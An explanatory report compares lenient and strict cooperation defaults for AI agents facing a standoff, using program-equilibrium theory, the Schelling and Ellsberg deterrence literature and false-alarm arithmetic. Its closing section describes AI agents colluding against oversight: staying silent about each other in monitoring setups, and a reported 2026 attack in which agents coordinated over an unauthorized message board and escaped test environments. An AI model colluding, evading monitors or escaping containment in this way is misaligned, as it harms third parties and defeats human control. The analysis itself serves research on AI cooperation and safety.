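# Lenient cooperation defaults as a safeguard against accidental conflict between AI systems

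## Agents that read each other's code before a standoff

An AI agent with a lenient cooperation default holds back in a dangerous standoff with another AI agent unless it has established that the other side is going to strike. This is meant to keep a misreading from starting a fight that neither side wanted. Under a strict default, the agent strikes unless the other side has shown that it will hold back. An agent might also delay the choice by waiting or seeking confirmation. The arguments about these options come from game theory, mathematical logic, the study of war and the history of nuclear false alarms, and nobody seems to have made the case for the lenient default in one place.

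Suppose two AI agents, A and B, each command a fleet of drones off the same disputed coast. Whichever fleet attacks first will do most of the damage. Before the fleets come into range, the agents show each other their code, and A has ten minutes to work out what B will do. Most of B's code is easy to follow, but its final decision runs through a large neural network that A can't make sense of in the time it has. When the ten minutes are up, A must decide what to do, having found no sign that B will attack and no assurance that it won't.

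### The payoffs

A standoff is any situation like this one, in which each side must choose between holding back and striking (or seizing something), and a wrong guess about the other has very bad consequences. Game theorists call holding back "cooperation" and striking "defection". A side's payoff is R if both cooperate, T if it alone defects, S if it alone cooperates, and P if both defect. The table gives A's payoffs in two invented games; B's are the same with the sides swapped.

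| A | B | A's payoff | Fear game | Temptation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | R | 0 | 2 |
| defects | cooperates | T | −60 | 3 |
| cooperates | defects | S | −100 | −1 |
| defects | defects | P | −80 | 0 |

The drones are playing the fear game, in which even a successful surprise attack is a disaster for the attacker, though a smaller one than being caught unprepared. Fear alone can start a war here, because an agent that is sure enough the other will attack does better by attacking too (−80 against −100), even though both sides would prefer peace. The temptation game, or prisoner's dilemma, is harder because defecting scores higher whatever the other side does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1). A has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that B will cooperate. When both players follow this reasoning, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

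### Games played by programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program game, in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly, as they would in ordinary game theory. Each program can read the other's text and then outputs an action. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

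His first example is a program that compares the other player's program with its own text, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players use this program in the temptation game, the texts match, both copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If B's designer swaps in something else, such as a program that always defects, the texts no longer match, A's program defects, and B gets 0 at best. So B's designer has no reason to make the swap, and neither does A's. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by replacing its own program. Cooperation is an equilibrium here, though it can't be one when the prisoner's dilemma is played once in the ordinary way.

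He also proved, more generally, that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs again compare texts and punish whoever deviates. These equilibria include bad outcomes, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that two programs that ignore their input and always defect are still in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

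The exact-copy program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Howard and McAfee. Its weakness is that it cooperates only with identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a single comment to one copy makes the two defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. They would also defect if one were written in C++ and the other in Python, and the programs of two drone fleets from rival manufacturers would never match. To cooperate with anything other than an exact copy of itself, A has to predict what B's program will do.

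### Proof and simulation

Agent A can try to predict agent B by searching for a formal proof, in a system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), that B's program will cooperate when it reads A's code. If the system proves only true statements and A finds such a proof, then B will cooperate. This works whatever programming language B's designers used. But the search can be slow. The simplest method checks every string of symbols in alphabetical order, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Faster methods exist, but they also need a limit on how long they search.

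The other way is to run B's program and watch what it does. If B does the same to A, the simulations nest forever and neither program reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. The chain ends when one of the nested programs cooperates without simulating. If that probability is 5%, the chain is 19 simulations deep on average, which may not fit into ten minutes. The program also cooperates 5% of the time against an opponent that always defects. The method doesn't extend easily to three players, because each simulation then starts almost two new ones on average and the process can go on forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this for programs that share a source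 of random numbers, by using those numbers to fix the depth of the simulation in advance.

Today's AI agents would probably do something looser than either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote strategies in Python, and each strategy received the other's code before play.

The models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) wrote parsers that analyzed the opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a language model as an approximate interpreter, which reads the opponent's code and infers what it does. This is quick and works on messy code, but the inference isn't guaranteed to be correct.

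### How an inspection comes back blank

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that artificial general intelligences could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied. Copies could also inspect each other in private and report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain, so that neither reveals its weak points. Clifton lists reasons why this might fail. Building a more transparent agent takes time, so whoever does it may fall behind. An AI system might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before it can scrutinise an opponent's workings.

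Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, so A may be unable to prove what B will do. A could simulate B without understanding its network, provided A has enough computing power. Clifton worries that simulating very complex agents could also take a lot of computing power, because their willingness to fight may depend on factors that nobody can summarise, and A could learn it only by running B through many hypothetical situations.

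A also has to consider whether the code it has read is the code that will run. B could hand over a doctored copy, or the code could be genuine while something else controls the weapons. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions having a trusted third party verify the source code, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has raised the possibility of delegating to subagents with auditable instructions. Both would help, but A would still need grounds to trust the third party or to believe that the subagent actually controls the weapons.

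Often A won't get B's code. Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that can only send each other queries, or that know little more than that they come from the same base model. They prove that if each side can change what its program does without changing anything the other side observes, the stable outcomes (setting aside randomised ones) are exactly those of the ordinary game without programs. The result also applies to testing B on sample inputs whenever B can tell a test from the real standoff. In the temptation game, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection. In the fear game, peace and war are both stable without any inspection, so peace remains possible, but A can't tell which of these outcomes it is in.

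### Strict and lenient programs

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, wrote down two programs that differ in what they do when the search for a proof comes up empty. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is the strict default:

```
DUPOC(k), facing program X:
    if a search finds a proof, at most k characters long, that X will cooperate: cooperate
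    otherwise: defect
```

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the lenient one:

```
CUPOD(k), facing program X:
    if a search finds a proof, at most k characters long, that X will defect: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

The number k is the proof budget, the maximum proof length the agent will search before it falls back on its default. Critch and colleagues illustrate it with a program that always defects. CUPOD(10) cooperates with this program, because a proof that it defects doesn't fit into ten characters, and gets the worst payoff in the game. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. The strict program has the opposite problem. Critch showed that when k is too small, an agent with the same rule defects even against a program that always cooperates.

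Two mistakes matter in a standoff. A false alarm is mistaking a side that would cooperate for one that will defect, as when a nuclear warning system reports missiles that nobody has launched. A miss is the reverse. In the fear game, A's false alarm leaves A with −60 and B with −100 when both could have had 0, and A's miss leaves A with −100 when striking back would have given it −80. A DUPOC that runs out of budget defects, and a CUPOD that runs out cooperates. If the proofs are sound and the code each program reads is the code the other side runs, DUPOC can make only false alarms, because it never cooperates with a side that defects, and CUPOD can make only misses, because it never defects against a side that cooperates.

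An agent with only partial information about its opponent loses that protection. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that starts from a set of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called the caution parameter. This version can cooperate and be attacked, because the real opponent may not be one of those programs. Raising the threshold makes the agent stricter, which leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

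Critch and colleagues count it in DUPOC's favour that it cooperates only with opponents it can understand. Because it doesn't cooperate with agents made of "spaghetti code" (code too tangled to analyse), designers have a reason to write agents that others can read. They also proved that with large budgets two DUPOCs cooperate with each other while two CUPODs defect, so the stricter program isn't simply the more belligerent one. But the incentive to write clearer code affects designers before the standoff, and by minute ten off the disputed coast it is too late to make B readable. If A can't analyse B's code, it attacks if it runs DUPOC and holds back if it runs CUPOD, whatever B intended. Neither program includes an option to wait, although Critch and colleagues note that an agent which reaches no conclusion might take a "further delay" action.

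## The case for cooperating when the prediction is unreliable

Critch and colleagues write that CUPOD, the lenient program, "gives the benefit of the doubt" to an opponent it can't work out. No single source makes the argument that this is the right choice in a standoff, so this section combines several. Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, economists who studied nuclear deterrence around 1960, worked out how to weigh a mistaken attack against mistaken restraint. Schelling also described how one side's readiness to strike makes the other side readier. Analysts of warning systems provide the statistics of alarms, and critics of quick-launch nuclear policies point out that nobody can call back a missile. None of these writers proposed a default for AI agents, and some of their results count against leniency. The payoffs and probabilities for the drone fleets are illustrations, and the calculations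 with them are this report's own.

### When striking beats holding back

Suppose A thinks that B will attack with probability p. In the fear game, A's expected payoffs are then:

```
hold back:   −100p
strike:      −60(1 − p) − 80p  =  −60 − 20p
```

Striking comes out ahead when p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, holding back gives −50 and striking gives −70, so A should hold back even though an attack is as likely as not. For any fear game in which a side that expects an attack does better by striking too, the rule is to strike when

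```
p > (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))
```

Here, A loses 60 (R − T) from a false alarm and 20 (P − S) from a miss, so it should strike only if an attack is more than three times as likely as peace.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the same condition in terms of odds. Peace is stable as long as the odds of an attack stay below the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. In Schelling's main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, which puts the threshold at 50%. The probability of an attack includes more than malice, since the other side might be irrational, have different payoffs from the ones everybody assumes, or launch by accident. A's doubts about a neural network it can't read fit this description well.

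In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called the threshold the "critical risk", the probability of an attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. His version assumes striking first has the same payoff whether or not the other side was about to attack, so it needs three payoffs instead of four.

When A learns nothing from inspecting B's code, p barely changes. A should then hold back unless it already thought an attack three times as likely as peace, whereas an agent with a strict default would strike and needlessly lose 60. This reasoning counts only A's own losses. If one or both fleets attack, the two sides lose 160 in total. Someone who cared equally about both sides would therefore never want A to strike first, because a strike replaces a possible peace with a certain loss.

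### What a first-strike advantage does

High stakes favour leniency only if they make a false alarm worse relative to a miss, and they can easily do the opposite. If every payoff in the game were ten times as large, the threshold would still be 0.75, because both mistakes would be ten times as bad. The destructiveness of a war between the fleets is therefore not in itself a reason for A to hold back.

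Suppose that a surprise attack by B would destroy A's whole fleet and leave its coast defenceless, so that S is −1,000 and the other payoffs are unchanged. A miss now lowers A's payoff by 920, while a false alarm still lowers it by 60. The threshold falls to 60/980, or about 6%, so A should attack even if it is 93% sure that B's intentions are peaceful. This is the most serious objection to the lenient default, and it applies even if A isn't aggressive and B isn't hostile.

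Ellsberg had the same worry about nuclear forces. If American bombers and missiles were very vulnerable, the Soviet Union would do far better by striking first than by being struck, so its critical risk would be low. A Soviet attack could then look rational in response to ambiguous signs of an American one, which he noted any warning system generates from time to time. His example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. They would have greatly increased the damage from an American first strike but added very little to American retaliation, since a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground. The Soviet Union would have needed to be less sure of an American strike to prefer striking first. Powerful drones that are easy to destroy would have the same effect on B.

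The threshold rises if the calculation includes the other side's losses, with S at −1,000. If A strikes on a false alarm, the two sides lose 1,060 in total, because B is now the one caught unprepared. If A misses a real attack, they lose 900 more than they would have in a mutual attack. The threshold for someone who weighs both sides equally is therefore about 54%. So the people living on both coasts might reasonably want the agents to be much more lenient than either agent's own payoffs would make it. But an agent that cares only about its own side will still strike whenever it believes the probability of an attack is above 6%.

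### Rare attacks and unreliable alarms

Whether A's estimate ever exceeds 75%, or 6%, depends on how common attacks are and how often its predictions are wrong. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American nuclear warning system, treats each signal as a reason to revise a prior degree of belief, because radar and satellites can miss attacks and raise false alarms. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* recommends a likelihood ratio test, which combines the prior probability of an attack with the warning system's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

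Suppose that one opponent in 10,000 is going to attack, and that A's detector raises an alarm for 99% of attackers and 1% of peaceful opponents. In a million standoffs, the detector will raise an alarm for 99 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 of the 999,900 peaceful opponents. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 1%. An agent that struck at every alarm would start about 10,000 wars to prevent 99 attacks. In the original fear game, it would lose about 608,000 points over the million standoffs, compared with 10,000 for an agent that never struck.

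More alarms could justify a strike. An alarm is 99 times as likely if B is an attacker as it is if B is peaceful, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. Two alarms bring the probability to about 50%, and three bring it to about 99%. With the threshold at 75%, A should hold back after two alarms and strike after three. An agent that does this loses about 8,100 points over the million standoffs, which is better than never striking. The argument therefore supports requiring a lot of evidence before a strike, but it doesn't rule out striking altogether.

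With the threshold at 6%, A should still hold back after one alarm and strike after two. The loss from being caught unprepared would have to exceed about 6,100 for a single alarm to justify a strike. The first-strike advantage therefore doesn't by itself justify abandoning the lenient default when attacks are this rare.

All of this assumes the alarms are independent. Two independent detectors will both raise a false alarm in only about one in 10,000 standoffs, so a second alarm is strong evidence. If the same cause sets off both detectors, the second alarm adds little or no evidence. The table shows the probability of an attack when the checks are fully independent, when a further check repeats an earlier false alarm one time in ten, and when it always does.

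| Alarms in a row | Independent checks | Repeats one time in ten | Always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 1% |

Even a modest overlap lowers A's estimate after three alarms from 99% to 49%, and A should still hold back in the original game. An agent that mistakes related alarms for independent ones will be far too confident. A could easily make this mistake if its three checks are three runs of the same model on the same code, since a passage that confuses one run will probably confuse the others.

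The alarms can also cause each other. An article from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how this could lead to nuclear war. After a false alarm, one side raises the readiness of its forces while it checks the warning. The other side detects this and responds, which seems to confirm the original alarm. A might arm its drones off the disputed coast because of a misreading, see B arm its own in reply, and count this as a second alarm.

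An inspection that reveals nothing could also be a bad sign, because an agent that plans to attack has more reason to be unreadable. But if the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, attackers would have to be about 30,000 times as likely as peaceful agents to be unreadable for that alone to justify a strike in the original game. A ratio that large is very unlikely, because ordinary neural networks are hard to read even when the agent is peaceful.

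The weakest part of the argument is the prior. Two fleets that face each other off a disputed coast are probably not on good terms, so 1 in 10,000 may be much too low. If the prior is 1 in 10, a single alarm raises the probability of an attack to about 92%, which justifies a strike in either version of the game. A blank inspection leaves it at around 10%, which is well below the 75% threshold but above the 6% threshold that applies with the large first-strike advantage, so in that version A should attack even without an alarm. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* lists the evidence available for estimating such probabilities among the method's main problems, and AI agents have no record of past standoffs from which to estimate a prior. Severity can also outweigh rarity. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which draws on data about deaths in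 past wars, concludes that nuclear-scale wars pose a growing risk even as their probability falls.

### Less to fear on both sides

A's prior also depends on how easily B is alarmed. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could frighten each other into a war through a "multiplier" effect, as each came to fear the other's fear. His first answer was mostly no. Suppose both sides know the chance that the other will attack for no good reason. If that chance is high enough to make one of them strike, both will. If it isn't, neither has anything to fear beyond that chance.

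Schelling got a different answer once he added an imperfect warning system, which might mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or a plane for a seagull. With a given system, a side can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms. A side that feels threatened will demand less evidence before it launches. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to demand less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, this process either settles down or keeps escalating. Even when it settles, each side is too quick to launch, and both would be better off if both were slower. Schelling compares them to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, who would each be safer if they could agree to be a little less ready to shoot on sight.

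Suppose the drone fleets are in the game where being caught unprepared means a loss of 1,000, with the original prior and independent detectors that pick up an attack whatever its cause. If B strikes after one alarm, it will attack a peaceful A by mistake in 1% of standoffs, about 100 times as often as it would attack on purpose. A has to include these mistaken attacks in its estimate, so one alarm puts the probability of an attack at about 50%, and A should strike after one alarm too. The same reasoning applies to B.

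If B is known to strike only after two alarms, it attacks by mistake once in 10,000 standoffs. A single alarm then leaves A's estimate of the chance of an attack at about 2%, below the 6% threshold for striking, so A should also require two. Striking after one alarm is also stable if both sides do it, but each then loses about 1.5 points per standoff on average, compared with about 0.03 when both require two. Requiring two alarms is in each agent's own interest, as long as it knows the other will not strike on doubtful evidence.

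In Schelling's model, the best agreement for two sides with identical warning systems and an equal chance of attacking on purpose would be to have no warning systems at all. One side's gain from a surprise attack is the other's loss, so these cancel out when both are equally likely to be the victim, leaving only the chance of avoiding war. The result fails if a successful surprise is worth more than peace, because each side then has a reason to attack an opponent that has no warning system. Schelling also remarks that it would apparently be stabilising if one side might fail to shoot when it should and the other side knew this. His example is a burglar who may have forgotten to load his gun.

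He was pessimistic about getting governments to agree on any of this. The settings of a warning system depend partly on the rules for future decisions, such as how long a government will wait to be sure, and outsiders can't see those rules. Agents that read each other's code might do better, because the code includes the rule for how much evidence to require, provided that the code they read is the code that runs. But reading the rule may not reassure them, since two CUPOD agents with large proof budgets defect against each other.

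### Strikes are final

If A holds back at minute ten and learns at minute eleven that B is attacking, it may still be able to respond. If it strikes at minute ten and learns at minute eleven that B was peaceful, it can't undo the attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, makes a related argument against keeping nuclear missiles on high alert. The United States and Russia can launch within minutes of a warning, before any incoming missiles land, and crews have three or four minutes to judge whether the warning is genuine. The group says this increases the chance of an accidental launch. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted strategic forces "that do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

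Because a strike can't be undone, holding back can be the better choice even when the probability of an attack is above the threshold for striking. Suppose that in the original fear game A puts the probability of an attack at 80%. If it has to choose once and for all, it should strike, since striking gives −76 on average and holding back gives −80. Now suppose A will get one more independent reading from its detector in time to act on it. If A waits for the reading and strikes only if there is another alarm, its expected payoff is about −64. Even if a real attack might land before the reading arrived, waiting is better unless the chance of that is more than about 74%.

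This argument also depends on the first-strike advantage. With S at −1,000, waiting for the extra reading is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit first is below about 0.6%. A can revise a decision to hold back only if its fleet survives until then. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models when intelligence analysts should warn a government, treats this as a question of timing. Analysts have to balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, and allow for the time the planned response takes.

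### When defecting always pays

The arithmetic so far doesn't help in the temptation game, where holding back gives A an average of 2 − 3p and striking gives it 3 − 3p. Striking is better by one point whatever the value of p, so there is no threshold. If A strikes a peaceful B, that also isn't a misreading, because A would have struck whatever it predicted.

The case for cooperating has to rest on how B's decision responds to A's program. Repeated standoffs can create such a response, since B can punish A in the next one, but a single encounter can be enough if the agents can learn something about each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows this for agents that see only a noisy measure of how different their programs are. Each program cooperates if the measure is at or below its own threshold. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between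 0 and 1.

If both players set the threshold at 1, they always cooperate, and neither gains by changing its program. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, it defects 20% of the time, but its opponent also defects 10% of the time because the programs have become less similar. In the paper's example, defecting gains a player 1 and the opponent's cooperation is worth 3, so the player gains 0.2 and loses 0.3. Cooperation holds even though neither side gets a reliable reading of the other, because any attempt to exploit the other side changes the reading that side gets.

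The rule that works here tolerates noise, but only up to a point. With thresholds of 1.2, a player could lower its own to 1.05, defect 10% of the time, and never trigger a defection in return. Programs that always cooperate can't sustain cooperation in this game either, because the other player loses nothing by defecting. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and when the experimenters started with random programs and trained each to do as well as possible against the other, the programs generally ended up defecting. Programs that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative outcomes.

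## The case for withholding cooperation until it is verified

A strict default makes A attack B just because it can't read B's code, which is hard to defend when only one opponent in 10,000 means harm. The arguments for a strict default come mostly from work on the prisoner's dilemma and on deterrence, and they concern the period long before minute ten, when designers are deciding what kind of agent to build and attackers are looking for a weakness.

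### A guarantee against exploitation

Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. Critch and colleagues proved that DUPOC, the strict program, has this property whatever its proof budget, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

CUPOD, the lenient program, has no such protection. With a budget of only ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects. In the notation Critch and colleagues use, just stating that the opponent will defect takes 24 characters, so no proof of it can fit in the budget. If A runs CUPOD with that budget and B always defects, A gets −1 and B gets 3 in the temptation game.

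With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and both sides get 0. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could probably write the proof out by hand.

If A runs DUPOC, it searches for a proof that B will cooperate. No such proof exists because the claim is false, so A's budget makes no difference against this opponent. A strict agent is therefore safe without understanding its opponent, but a lenient agent is safe only if it can work out what its opponent will do, and the opponent's designers choose how hard that is. They could make B attack only if the last digit of the result of some enormous calculation is even, having already checked that it is. Unless there is a shortcut, A would have to complete the whole calculation within its ten minutes to prove that B will attack.

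Cecilia Tilli makes a similar point, without mentioning proofs, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She suggests that how easily others can exploit an agent may depend heavily on what the agent assumes about things it doesn't know. A default is an assumption of this kind. Tilli doesn't say which assumptions are desirable, but she warns that today's language models may cooperate in experiments because they are bad at strategy, so their cooperation is weak evidence that leniency would be safe among more capable agents.

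Barasz and colleagues go further and argue that an agent shouldn't cooperate with opponents that cooperate with everyone. Their program PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. They compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus, which could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't. Nobody thinks the host should repay the virus by infecting friends. Critch and colleagues add that programs like PrudentBot might drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for the unconditional defectors that exploit them to survive.

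This reasoning fits the temptation game much better than the fear game, in which A loses 60 points by attacking a trusting opponent. The guarantee is also worth less in the fear game, where DUPOC saves 20 points for each attacker and loses 60 for each peaceful opponent it can't verify. Suppose again that one opponent in 10,000 is an attacker, and that A can't read any of its opponents. Over a million standoffs, a strict agent would give up about 60 million points to save 2,000. Even if an agent caught unprepared lost 1,000 points, the strict agent would save only 92,000.

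The guarantee also requires that the code A reads is the code that runs, and Barasz and colleagues describe a perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial. An agent with only partial information about its opponent can be strict and still get exploited. The remaining advantage of strictness is practical, because designers can predict the mistakes of a strict agent with a small budget, while a lenient agent's mistakes depend on how cunning its opponents are.

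### Rewards for readable code

The default also affects what kind of agents people build. Suppose B's designers can write either clear code, which A will understand completely, or obscure code, which A won't understand at all. The table shows B's payoff in the temptation game.

| B's code | B's action | Payoff against a lenient A | Payoff against a strict A |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
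| obscure | cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| clear | defects | 0 | 0 |
| obscure | defects | 3 | 0 |

If A is lenient, clarity never helps B, whose best choice is an obscure program that defects, whereas a strict A makes a clear program that cooperates the best choice. This seems to be the best argument for the strict default, because it depends on how A's policy changes its opponents' programs, not on how likely an attack is.

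Critch and colleagues point out that, with a large enough budget, DUPOC cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with agents whose own cooperation is easy to verify. It therefore rewards readable agents and the agents that reward them. They leave open whether a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until every agent did the same.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated something close to it with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each program's share of the population grew when it scored above average in the temptation game. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In some runs only DUPOC survived, and in most it shared the population with two others, one of which was the unconditional cooperator. Defectors could have invaded a population of only unconditional cooperators, but none of the eight programs could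 do better against DUPOC than DUPOC itself. However, each program could see the others' full code, so the simulation doesn't cover honest agents that nobody can read.

Critch and colleagues also suggest that human institutions about to reveal their inner workings, deliberately or not, should consider first moving from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones, under which an institution cooperates once it knows that the other will. Some organisations get along mainly because they don't understand each other well, and would turn hostile if they could confidently predict hostility. If they open their books, a prediction of hostility can fulfil itself, as it does when two CUPODs with large budgets read each other. Under DUPOC-like policies, each could send inspectors to examine the other's rules, culture and staff, and the two could then sign a document setting out the findings. The document would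 have no legal force, but both would cooperate because each could see that the other was ready to.

In the disputed coast example, this advice applies only if the fleets can inspect each other. Critch and colleagues address institutions that are becoming open, whereas A is facing an agent that has tried to be open and failed. A defender of the lenient default would say that the table leaves out why most code is obscure. B's designers may have used a large neural network because it flies drones well, not to hide anything. If clear code isn't available to them, or would leave them with a much worse fleet, the strict default can't make them write it. It only lowers their peaceful agent's payoff from 2 to −1, or from 0 to −100 in the fear game.

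The downside of withholding cooperation depends on how much an inspection usually reveals. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that get only partial information about each other, and measured how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity an inspection had to remove for full cooperation to last. In one set of tests, the information reflected how the programs behave. Programs that cooperated when they assigned at least a 50% probability to facing a suitable partner needed inspections that removed 14% of the uncertainty. Programs with an 80% threshold needed inspections that removed 48%, and programs that required certainty needed to know exactly which program they faced. A default that insists on proof also requires certainty, and A can learn far less than that about a neural network in ten minutes.

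Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs that each cooperate with any opponent they can prove will cooperate, but whose own cooperation takes stronger axioms than usual to prove. An agent that decides purely by proof and defects against unconditional defectors will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the most demanding members of the family. Lenient agents of this type fail too, so the result counts more against relying on proof than against strictness.

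The lenient default affects honest designers less than it appears from the table. In the fear game, B gets −60 from an obscure attack on a lenient A and 0 from peace, so a designer who expects peace has no reason to hide anything. Only opponents that would gain from an attack have a reason to be obscure, but A most needs to read those opponents.

### Restraint the other side can count on

Military strategists would worry about announcing a lenient default. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that planners traditionally look at an enemy's capabilities and not its intentions, but that deterrence is about intentions, including one's own. A country that plainly doesn't want a war has to convince its enemy that it would fight one if it had to. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes a deterrent threat as a trip wire that the defender sets up, leaving the next move to the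 opponent with no time limit.

If A runs CUPOD, the trip wire works only once A has established that B is attacking. If B knows this, it has a reason to make its attack ambiguous. It could jam A's sensors, fly its drones in a pattern that looks like an exercise, or hide the decision to attack in a network that A can't analyse. Neither Schelling nor the lecture notes draw this conclusion, but it follows from their account if A's restraint is public and doubt is easy to create. Duclaux and colleagues analyse the case where doubt is easiest to create, in which B can change what its program does without A noticing. A lenient A that would have cooperated with the original program will then also cooperate with a hostile replacement.

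Publishing a lenient default may also weaken deterrence, because it makes the defender's response easier to predict. Ben-Haim, in *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, argues that a planner may reject the option with the better expected outcome because it is much more uncertain. An attacker that expects to win might therefore decide not to attack if it can't predict how the defender will react.

Schelling thought that chance could make a threat more believable. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers arguing at the edge of a crevasse while roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to escape the danger. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A strict default resembles it, since A's own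 uncertainty might start a disastrous war without A deliberately choosing one.

Kristofer Seibt, writing in the US Army War College's War Room, applies the idea to Taiwan, where he thinks American deterrence is losing credibility because of distance and China's greater stake in the outcome. He suggests that a threat with an element of chance might make deterrence hold, but he calls the strategy precarious because it relies on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders.

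In the climbing example, the threatener is also in danger because the rope ties both climbers together. Likewise, A loses 60 in the fear game when it strikes on a false alarm. A strict default is also a poor trip wire, because B can set it off without doing anything. To deter B, A must both threaten it and promise that it will be safe if it stays where it is. If B is peaceful but unreadable, and knows that A will strike anything it can't verify, B expects −100 from holding back and −80 from attacking, so A's attempt at deterrence gives B a reason to attack.

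The risk of accidental war is also not a substitute for military strength. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram models conventional wars that might escalate by accident into nuclear ones. Extra conventional forces change the balance of power, but they also affect how long a war lasts and therefore how likely an accident is. He finds that a state that takes this risk into account may need larger conventional forces to deter its opponent.

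The strategists' objection is strongest when A holds back throughout the attack. A could instead announce that it will hold back while it is in doubt and retaliate once it is sure. B then gains from creating doubt only if it can do most of its damage before the doubt clears up. A loses much less by being lenient if its fleet can survive the first blow.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

In most of the examples so far, everyone would benefit if A and B cooperated, but cooperation isn't always good for everyone. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperation and follows earlier work in treating it as one of the core ways groups of AI agents fail, alongside conflict and miscoordination. A default that makes agents cooperate more readily could reduce conflict but increase collusion.

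Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where cooperation between AI agents works against humans. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI have one agent check or challenge another on behalf of humans. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both would prefer that neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping quiet. CUPOD would then keep quiet about the other agent unless it could prove that the other was about to report it. Anyone who relied on those reports would want agents that report by default.

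Duclaux and colleagues cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of AI agents working together in a way that is hard to explain. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days through a message board they weren't supposed to have. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't swarm and escape from test environments.

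These agents did much more than hold back, since they shared information, made sacrifices for each other, and harmed a third party. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) notes that the collusion left none of the agents worse off, so it defines collusion by whether the agents' actions harm other agents or outsiders, as judged by someone such as the platform's operator. By that standard, two drone fleets that don't attack each other aren't colluding, as long as the people on both coasts are better off.

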